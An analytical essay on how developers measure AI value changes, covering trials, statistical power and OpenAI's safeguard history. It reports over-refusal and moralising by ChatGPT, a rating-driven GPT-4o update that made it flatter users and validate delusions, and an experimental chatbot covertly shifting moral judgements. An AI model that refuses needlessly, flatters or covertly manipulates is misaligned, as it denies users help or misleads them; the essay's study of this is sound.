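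These figures apply only if everyone in the study brings a conflict to the assistant, but in the invented example only one user in ten does. Suppose the company instead asks users of all kinds whether they apologised after their latest quarrel, and 30% of those with the old version say yes. The update can affect only a tenth of the people in the group that has it, so their rate rises to 30.2%. Detecting that 0.2-point difference requires about 825,000 people per group, nearly a hundred times as many as before.

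Studying only the users who bring a conflict would cost the company much less. It would need about 84,000 users per group to find 8,400 who do. But the results could mislead, because the update may change who brings a conflict. If easily offended users stop asking a blunt assistant about their quarrels, those who remain may be people who apologise readily, and the update will look better than it is.

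A company with 100 million users has more than enough people for any of these studies. Getting the answers is harder, because the chat log doesn't show whether anyone apologised. If one user in ten answers a survey, getting 825,000 answers per group would require more than 16 million invitations in total.

A study of this size would also be poor at finding rare harms. In the example, the update seriously distresses one in 50,000 of the users who bring a conflict. A group of 8,400 would have about an 85% chance of containing no such case. A company that relied only on this study could find the benefit and miss the 200 people in serious distress. Even a company that measures benefits well therefore still needs incident reports.

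### Why a larger before-and-after comparison does not help

Many companies would find it simpler to release the update to everyone and compare the rate of apologies before and after. This works only if the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. If it drifts for some other reason, the comparison measures

true effect + (monthly drift × months between measurements) + chance error

Suppose the update raises the rate at which people apologise by two points, while the background rate falls by one point a month. Measurements one month apart will show a rise of one point. Measurements two months apart will show no change, and after three months the update will appear to have made people less willing to apologise. If the background rate is rising instead, an update with no effect will look beneficial.

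A larger sample reduces only the chance error. With answers from 10 million users each month, the margin of error would be about 0.04 points, but one month's drift would still put the estimate off by a point. The problem is worse if the company surveys all its users, because the effect it hopes to find is then only 0.2 points, a fifth of that drift.

The figure of a point a month is invented, but use of AI can change very quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by the same team as the self-harm case study in the previous section, estimates that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. When use grows this fast, an assistant's users in December may differ a good deal from its users in January. If the newcomers are less inclined to apologise, the average falls even though no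 individual has changed.

The assistants were also changing. The same paper estimates that ChatGPT gave undesirable replies in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, and in about 8% by the last three months of that year. These newer estimates show harm per conversation falling between the two years, while the team's earlier estimates showed it rising. Both sets of estimates rest on rough assumptions, but a company that made an unrelated value change in the summer of 2025 could easily have taken credit for the improvement.

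A company with a long run of earlier data could estimate the drift and subtract it, but this works only if the drift would have continued at the same pace. A holdout group of randomly chosen users who keep the old behaviour avoids that assumption because outside influences affect both groups alike.

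## What controlled trials have found when they looked for benefits

A comparison with a holdout group is one kind of controlled trial. Several teams have run other kinds, randomly assigning people to different conversations, or to none, and then measuring their beliefs, moral judgements, behaviour or well-being, sometimes weeks later. Some found lasting changes that users' ratings would not have revealed. Others found no benefit, even though many participants seemed to think there was one.

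### Advice and well-being

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Everyone talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in eight of the groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth talked about hobbies. About 95% of all participants answered another survey two to three weeks later.

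By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, because the chatbot had made suggestions to them too. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, but the researchers relied on self-reports.

The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey. People whose assistant had access to personal details about them followed its advice a little more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly better well-being at the second survey than people whose assistant lacked those details. Their well-being was still no better than the hobby group's.

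A company that surveyed only the people who followed the advice would have formed a much better impression of it. Those people rated the advice's effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't followed it, and their well-being had improved more. But the same was true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change something in their lives, whatever the suggestion.

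Apparent harms can mislead in the same way. In every group, about 6–8% of people got markedly worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. People who had only talked about hobbies got worse about as often as people who had received advice. Someone who became depressed after taking a chatbot's advice might well blame the advice even if it wasn't the cause, and a journalist might agree.

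Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped, or harmed, by the same amount. The trial also measured only the well-being of the person who asked for advice, so it would have missed any benefit to others, such as a sister who received an apology.

### False beliefs

There is stronger evidence that a conversation can correct a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, in a trial they published in 2024 and return to in *Just the Facts* (2026). The conversation weakened the belief, and the effect was still about as large two months later.

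The new paper adds two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why, then rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. In one experiment, 336 people discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, and their average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9. In a control group of 203 people who talked to the model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, the average fell by 1.4 points. Among participants who initially leaned towards believing their theory, 23% of those who discussed it with the model ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of those in the control group.

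The other experiment tested why this works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version, in which GPT-4 tried to persuade people, reduced belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the model to inform people instead, but by only 3.8 points when they told it to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller ones. Still, an assistant can apparently produce much of this benefit by answering people's actual reasons with relevant evidence, even if it doesn't set out to change their minds.

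People gave these ratings in paid online surveys, and in the two new experiments they gave them only right after the conversation. The evidence that the effect lasts therefore comes from the 2024 trial. But if it does last, it is a good example of a benefit that leaves little evidence.

### Moral judgements

An AI can also shift moral judgements, although it is harder to say when that is an improvement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant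 had rated above five and for strictness on those rated below five.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts went in both directions and were still there two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a person can notice an argument without liking the chatbot any more or less. A company that compared these two chatbots by their ratings would have seen no clear difference, even though one of them had changed people's moral judgements.

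The sample was small and consisted of young people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. The chatbot was far more directive than an ordinary assistant, since it was designed solely to move one rating in a chosen direction. It always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate a second time. The stable average for the neutral chatbot doesn't rule out drift as the explanation, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation, but a larger trial that chose the direction at random would be more convincing.

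In an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. This is mildly reassuring, but it would not protect people from an assistant that argues well for a bad conclusion.

### Remorse without a change in behaviour

The trial that comes closest to measuring how people treat each other found no benefit. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited people whose comments moderators had removed and software had rated as toxic to talk to a chatbot about how they behaved online. The researchers randomly assigned some of the 893 unpaid volunteers to a control group that didn't have the conversation, then followed everyone's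 public comments for four weeks.

The first chatbots asked users why they had written the removed comment, and many became defensive or found the bot condescending. The researchers then tried a more casual chatbot that invited users to reflect on online behaviour in general. The share of hostile chats fell from 29% to 11%, and about a third of users now reflected on their own conduct. Some thanked the bot, and one called the chat "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity.

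But being offered a conversation didn't measurably change people's behaviour. Their comments were just as toxic on average as those of the control groups, and moderators removed them about as often. Users who had reflective conversations did not improve more than the others.

Foote and colleagues suggest that some users may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, while others may have been sincere but failed to follow through. They also suggest that the chatbot may have mainly influenced people who rarely misbehaved and had little room to improve, since the people who were most toxic beforehand tended to have the most hostile conversations.

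The trial may also have been too small to detect an effect. Its 893 participants were split into seven groups, averaging fewer than 130 each, whereas the previous section's example needed about 8,400 per group to detect a change of two percentage points. Pooling the chatbot groups revealed no effect either, though that comparison could still have missed a modest one. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current assistant might do better. The trial does show that an emotionally moving transcript is poor evidence of a change in conduct.

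### Longer use

A single conversation gives people little exposure to a chatbot compared with daily use. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot kept no information about the user from day to day. Another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire. People grew to feel closer to the chatbot over the five days, but personalisation had no detectable effect on this increase or on how often they accepted impossible suggestions from it.

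One possible side effect was that, after five days, people who had used the unpersonalised version or the one with summaries were less comfortable than before about asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile were about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Every group used a chatbot, though, so the trial can't show that the conversations caused the decline. The topics included repairing strained relationships, but the main questions were about the chatbot, advice and sharing personal information, so the results don't show whether anyone repaired a relationship.

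In a much larger French trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and led them to eat more dinners alone. According to Fortune (2026), the trial included 12,365 people, and those in the chatbot group enjoyed their conversations. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore have missed this harm as easily as it would miss a diffuse benefit.

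PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned students to text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write one sentence a day in a journal. Texting another student reduced loneliness. Texting the chatbot improved students' mood immediately afterwards, but by the end of the trial they were as lonely as those who had kept the journal.

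These trials told people to use a chatbot, and people who seek one out may fare differently. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), based on another 28-day trial, makes this distinction in its title. The full title adds that such support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it.

### What the conversation replaces

Whether a chatbot looks helpful also depends on the alternative. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that chatbot use has no fixed effect, because an effect is always a difference:

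effect = outcome with the chatbot − outcome with whatever the person would otherwise have done

Whether a chatbot appears to help or harm people can depend on what it is compared with. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. The chatbot therefore looks more useful than YouTube, but no more useful than talking to a stranger. The study did not compare it with time spent with friends or family, and in that comparison it might have looked harmful.

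In one pair of experiments that Tappin describes, people who used ChatGPT to explore crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. Chatbots did better than material written by scientific organisations in some studies and worse in others. Most of this research used older models, so the results may be different with newer ones.

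The average effect across a population depends on how many people give up each alternative. As an invented example, suppose an evening with a chatbot leaves people three points less lonely than an evening alone, but two points lonelier than an evening with a friend. If a share *s* of users would otherwise have been alone and the rest would have seen a friend, the average reduction in loneliness is

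3*s* − 2(1 − *s*) = 5*s* − 2

which is positive only if more than 40% of them would have been alone. No amount of data about the conversations themselves can supply *s*. Tappin thinks researchers should collect much better evidence on what chatbots replace, but he warns that this will be difficult. People may misremember what they used to do, and the alternatives themselves change as AI spreads. The friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

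His argument can't explain all of the disagreement about loneliness. In another experiment in the same study, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who carried on as usual. The French trial also had a comparison group that carried on as usual, but it found the opposite. Some of the difference must come from the length of the trial, the people in it or the kind of conversation.

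The most direct way to test a value change is to compare the new version of the assistant with the previous one. The sycophancy experiments of Cheng and colleagues compared a more flattering model with a less flattering one. Tappin objects that most people would not otherwise turn to the less flattering model, and that a spouse or friend might take their side even more readily. The objection matters for judging whether chatbots are good for society, but a developer choosing between a more and a less flattering version needs the comparison that Cheng and colleagues made.

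If the change drives people away, its effect also depends on what they turn to instead. Some users who dislike a more candid assistant will switch to a more flattering one, and others will talk to a friend. A trial should therefore follow everyone assigned the new version, including those who stop using it.

### What a missing trace can mean

Several of these trials measured something quite different from what the conversations or ratings suggested.

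| Trial | What a developer could have seen | What the trial found |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Similar ratings for both chatbots | Moral judgements still shifted after two weeks |
| Foote and colleagues | Remorse and thanks in some chats | No measurable change in behaviour |
| Luettgau and colleagues | People who took the advice felt better | No lasting gain over a chat about hobbies |
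| Fréget and colleagues | People enjoyed the conversations | More loneliness |

At least some diffuse effects can therefore be measured, and a lack of reports doesn't show that a change did no good. But it doesn't show that there is a large hidden benefit either, because the chance that a benefit will be detected is unknown. In the invented example from the first section, two reports of a benefit came from 200,000 extra apologies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the developer. Two reports would be just as likely from 2,000 extra apologies that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The update does ten times as much good as harm in the first case, but only a tenth as much in the second.

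The trials also provide the least evidence about conduct, where moral benefits matter most. The clearest positive results concern people's beliefs or their judgements of imaginary cases, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire. Only Foote and colleagues tracked how people treated others, and they found no improvement. A developer that expects a more candid assistant to make its users kinder is assuming that changes in judgement lead to changes in conduct, which these trials haven't shown.

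### Trials of changes that developers have released

No AI developer appears to have published a randomised trial that tested a value change it had released and measured how users reasoned or treated other people afterwards. Companies may have run such trials privately. The Google DeepMind study of personalisation comes close, but it compared versions that the researchers built for the study and measured few effects on anyone other than the user.

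Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They measured outcomes such as loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. They varied whether participants used text or voice and what kind of conversation they had, but did not compare an assistant before and after a change in its values.

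Developers' published research on changes to their assistants' values is mostly about how the assistants behave. For example, Anthropic's figures on sycophancy in relationship guidance cover what Claude wrote, but don't show whether users then treated their partners any better.

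## How the visible record pushes developers towards caution

Without a controlled trial, a developer that relies on the visible record can reverse a change that does far more good than harm. How often this happens is less clear, because other pressures push companies and regulators to take more risk.

### Deciding from reports alone

Suppose a value change produces B benefits and H harms, and one harm counts as much as w benefits. The net value of the change is

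B − wH

If p_b and p_h are the detection probabilities of a benefit and a harm, then the net value of the reported effects is on average

p_b·B − w·p_h·H

The table applies both formulas to the invented example of the more candid assistant.

| | All cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra apologies | 200,000 | 2 |
| Cases of serious distress | 200 | 10 |
| Net value, if one case of distress counts as 100 apologies | +180,000 | −998 |
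| Weight of one case of distress at which the update breaks even | 1,000 | 0.2 |

A developer who added up the reports would reverse an update worth 180,000 apologies. If every case is counted, the update is worth keeping as long as one case of serious distress matters less than 1,000 apologies. A developer who counted only the reported cases would keep it only if one case of serious distress mattered less than a fifth of an apology, and hardly anyone would accept that weighting.

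The break-even weight has fallen by a factor of 5,000, which is exactly the detection ratio. Dividing the second formula by p_b shows why:

B − w·(p_h ÷ p_b)·H

A developer who decides from reports acts like one who knows every outcome but multiplies the weight of each harm by the detection ratio. If they think one case of serious distress matters as much as 100 apologies, they will act as though it mattered as much as 500,000. With only two expected reports of a benefit, they would keep the update only if it caused less than one case of serious distress in 10 million conflicts, a test that an excellent update and a terrible one would both fail.

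A ratio far below 5,000 can cause the same mistake. In the example, the good outweighs the bad by ten to one, so the developer will get the answer wrong whenever a harm is more than ten times as likely as a benefit to be reported. If the good outweighed the bad by only two to one, a ratio above two would be enough.

The same imbalance makes new restrictions look better than they are, because people notice the harms that stop but seldom notice the benefits lost with them. Caution can also favour changing the assistant, as when the existing version has already led to lawsuits.

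### Blame and lawsuits

People often blame someone more for causing a harm than for allowing an equal one, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. A user distressed by an update can blame the company that released it. Shelving an update only leaves things as they were, so if the update would have led a man to apologise to his sister, she has no reason to connect the missing apology with the company.

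She can't sue over the missing apology either, though a bereaved family can sue over a death. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) make a similar point about medicine. Patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about an experimental drug's side effects than its manufacturer does, because the manufacturer's shareholders would pay for any wrongful death litigation. AI companies now face lawsuits of this kind. According to OpenAI, a court has brought together a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single proceeding in California.

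This pressure would remain even if companies could see every effect. Suppose that each case of serious distress costs the company as much, in legal fees and bad publicity, as L apologies are worth to it. If the company knows about every case and every apology, it will break even on the update when w + L = 1,000. If w is 100 and L is above 900, the company will reverse the update even though it knows the update did ten times as much good as harm. But liability also does some good, since a company that never had to pay for serious harms might give them too little weight.

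### Bastiat's broken window

The best-known older version of this argument is in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, an 1850 pamphlet by the French economist Bastiat. A boy breaks a window, and his father pays a glazier six francs to replace it. Onlookers console the father by saying that accidents keep glaziers in work. They can see the glazier's six francs, but not the shoes the father would otherwise have bought. The glazier has gained only what the shoemaker lost, and the father has lost a window.

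Bastiat's onlookers overlook a cost because they are looking at a benefit. A developer who sees the harm and misses the apologies makes the opposite mistake. Bastiat thought the distinction between seen and unseen effects applied to morals as well, and warned that the sweeter a habit's first fruits, the more bitter the later ones often are, which fits a flattering assistant better than a candid one.

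Bastiat's example is also easier than the developer's problem. The father can spend his six francs only once, so some other trade must have lost exactly six francs. A developer has no such rule for working out how many apologies an update has produced. Bastiat's argument is a good reason to look for unseen benefits, but it can't show that they exist or how large they are.

### Approving bad drugs and delaying good ones

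Drug regulators face a similar choice, which economists have tried to quantify. A regulator that approves a harmful drug will probably hear from the victims, but if it delays a good drug, the patients who die waiting appear to have died of their disease.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 American law that required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked. Before then, they only had to show that it was safe. The law grew out of hearings about overpriced drugs of doubtful value, but Peltzman doubts it would have passed without thalidomide, which European mothers had taken before giving birth to babies with deformities. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use.

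Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of the drop was due to the 1962 law, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962 on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from the effective drugs they never got than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

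The model rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the article leaves out the law's effects on drug safety. A comparison with Britain gives the model some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Mulligan (2022) revisited Peltzman's work and concluded that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which suggests how much harm a delay can do.

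However, the law that Peltzman criticised also makes drug companies collect evidence of benefit. The law was a reaction to a visible harm, and it made benefits easier to see, but it led to fewer new drugs.

Montazerhodjat and Lo asked how strict the FDA's standard of proof should be. By convention, a drug that doesn't work should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. A stricter threshold keeps out more of the drugs that don't work, but also more of those that do. The researchers estimated how much each mistake would harm patients and looked for the threshold that minimised the total expected harm.

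"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" rates the severity of diseases on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability they caused in the United States in 2010. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the harm from the side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one. The best limit on the chance that a useless drug passes its trial was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual limit of 2.5% was too strict for 20 of the 25 leading causes of death in the analysis and too lax for the other five.

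The exact numbers depend on some strong assumptions, including a 50% prior probability that a drug works. The published version of the paper (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which lead to the same conclusions.

Montazerhodjat and Lo write that the usual standards came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, so regulators' fear of being blamed for a bad drug may not explain the strict threshold. A single standard for every disease will be too strict for some and too lax for others, whether or not regulators fear blame.

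Regulators can also come under pressure to approve too much. In an FDA oral history, one speaker recalls a 1974 hearing at which several of the agency's reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or even unsafe. A company waiting for approval knows what a delay is costing it and can argue for approval, even if the patients who would benefit from the drug can't.

Health agencies count deaths from pancreatic cancer whether or not anyone has a drug for it, so researchers can estimate how many deaths result from a delay in releasing one. AI developers have no comparable record, because nobody counts the family quarrels that fairer advice from an AI might have ended.

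### ChatGPT's mental health safeguards

OpenAI's response to reports of users in crisis shows how this pressure affects an AI company. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. It had planned to write about users in distress after its next major update, but said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more sooner. The cases changed at least the timing of the announcement. They may have changed less about the work itself, since OpenAI said it was already improving how its models responded to distress.

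OpenAI also admitted in the post that its safeguards had failed in some cases. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many more messages, give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI's filters had also let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

The changes came quickly. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise and support people in distress more reliably.

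OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported later that month that the new model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted in conversations about suicide, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI itself defined good and bad responses, with advice from mental health experts. In a separate check, clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

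OpenAI also estimated how many users showed signs of distress each week, including the 0.15% mentioned earlier who showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. None of these figures shows whether the people who received better responses were safer afterwards. The post also gives no estimate of any downsides the changes had for other users.

There must have been some downside, because no system can pick out only the users who need help. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept false alarms in its measurements to catch enough of the real cases. The same is true of a system that decides when ChatGPT should respond more carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, 150 would show such signs. The system would catch 135 of them and flag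 about 1,000 people who were in no danger.

Seven in eight of the flagged users would therefore get a hotline number or a worried reply that they didn't need. If each false alarm is a brief annoyance, the system is still worthwhile as long as a careful reply to someone at risk outweighs about seven annoyances. The harm becomes serious only if the assistant stops helping people with problems they wanted to discuss.

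Safeguards can also have small benefits spread across many users. In OpenAI's example of a good response, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT replies warmly but encourages them to value other people too. If replies like this lead many users to see their friends slightly more often, OpenAI is as unlikely to hear about it as about the apologies in the invented example. Under-reporting of benefits can therefore make a safeguard look worse than it is, as well as better.

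### How quickly the restrictions loosened

OpenAI received complaints about the new safeguards within weeks. In September, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responding to "strong reactions" from users. Turley explained that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic became sensitive or emotional.

On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would relax the restrictions in most cases. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) reports that the change followed feedback that ChatGPT had become less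 expressive. The announcement came 11 days after the update to the default model and 13 days before the company published its results.

Loosening the restrictions drew political criticism. Sherwood News reports that Senator Josh Hawley responded by asking whether these restrictions were why ChatGPT had been recommending that children harm and kill themselves. Even so, OpenAI loosened its models' restrictions further in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that users had found the previous version overly cautious or preachy, and that the new one "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and moralising introductions. For example, when a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, the old version began with a long explanation of what it couldn't do, while the new version asked about the bow and the distance.

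OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly worse than the previous version on some safety tests. These tests measured the percentage of responses that kept to OpenAI's safety policies in deliberately difficult conversations.

| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Self-harm, simulated long conversations | 92.0% | 91.1% |
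| Mental health, simulated long conversations | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated long conversations | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Unnecessary refusals | not published | not published |

OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in tests with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The update changed many things at once, so the scores may have changed for reasons other than the effort to reduce refusals.

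OpenAI reported the safety scores to a tenth of a percentage point but gave no figure for the improvement it advertised, so outsiders can't tell how often either version refused a reasonable request or lectured someone who had asked for advice. This is a small example of the imbalance within a company's own testing, though it didn't lead to excessive caution here because OpenAI accepted the lower scores.

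### How strong the evidence for over-caution is

The first half of this history fits the model well. A few acute harms became widely known, and OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people without publishing an estimate of what they would lose. But the old safeguards had failed in ways that OpenAI itself described, so the tightening may have been right. We can't call it excessive without measuring what other users lost, and OpenAI has published only limited checks of this kind. In May 2026, it reported on safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the feature. This suggests that the feature didn't annoy users, but it doesn't show whether the responses were equally good for them.

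Some safeguards also avoid most of the trade-off. For example, OpenAI lets adult users choose a trusted contact who can receive an alert if the user may be at risk. People who don't want the feature can ignore it.

OpenAI has also been accused of being too lax. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claims that the company intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards before his death. This is a claim in a lawsuit, not a finding, but if it is true, the fear of visible harm wasn't strong enough to stop the company from taking a serious risk.

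Developers' own documents recognise that caution has downsides. Claude's Constitution treats excessive caution as a real risk and says that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. The Model Spec similarly has a rule against moralising about a lawful business plan. These documents tell an AI not to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe, but they don't specify the weight w in the model, which is how many needless refusals would be worth accepting to prevent one serious harm.

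The drawbacks that OpenAI did hear about were also ones that users notice while chatting and can complain about at once. Users said ChatGPT was less enjoyable, less expressive, too quick to refuse and too preachy. A user may call an assistant preachy because it lectures them about archery, or because it suggests, fairly, that they owe their sister an apology. If a company trains its model to avoid both, it will get fewer complaints, but some users may not make apologies they owe.

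## How user approval pushes developers towards pleasing behaviour

Besides complaining, users give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers, and come back the next day or don't. These signals reach the company quickly and in far greater numbers than incident reports. But they reflect how a reply felt to the user, not its later consequences or its effects on other people. A company that trains its assistant to earn approval can therefore make it more flattering without meaning to.

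### What approval measures

Suppose the more candid assistant in the invented example also annoys some people, so that the share of rated conversations about conflicts that get a thumbs-up falls from 80% to 78%. By the formula for statistical power given earlier, a company would need about 6,500 ratings per group to detect this drop. That is not much easier than detecting the two-point rise in apologies, which took about 8,400 answers per group. But the company receives ratings without asking for them, whereas it would have to run a survey to get figures on apologies. If users rate one in every hundred of the 10 million monthly conversations about conflicts, the company will receive 100,000 ratings a month.

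Return visits are harder to interpret than ratings. Someone may come back because the advice worked or because they have started to depend on the assistant. Someone who has made up with their sister may have no reason to return. Daily and weekly return rates became ChatGPT's key measures of success under Nick Turley, according to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

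A company can also release an update because users like it, without being able to describe what has changed. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer", based on experiments and feedback. The company said it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed but was still researching how to measure and communicate such changes. Users may have preferred the new version because it reasoned more clearly or because it flattered them more.

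Enthusiastic praise from users can look like evidence of benefit when it is a sign of harm. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the *Times* report, says that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder's summary, the chatbot had been validating delusions.

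### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made its best-known mistake of this kind when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

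An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.8.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

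Training favours the candid reply below 25% and the flattering one above it. The primary signal still favours the candid reply in every row, but above 25% it no longer determines the outcome. This can happen without anyone deciding that the assistant should flatter people.

OpenAI's standard tests of the updated model generally gave good results. None measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another reprint of the *Times* report, describes how engineers narrowed many candidates to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. User approval therefore shaped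 the update both in training and in the company's choice between versions.

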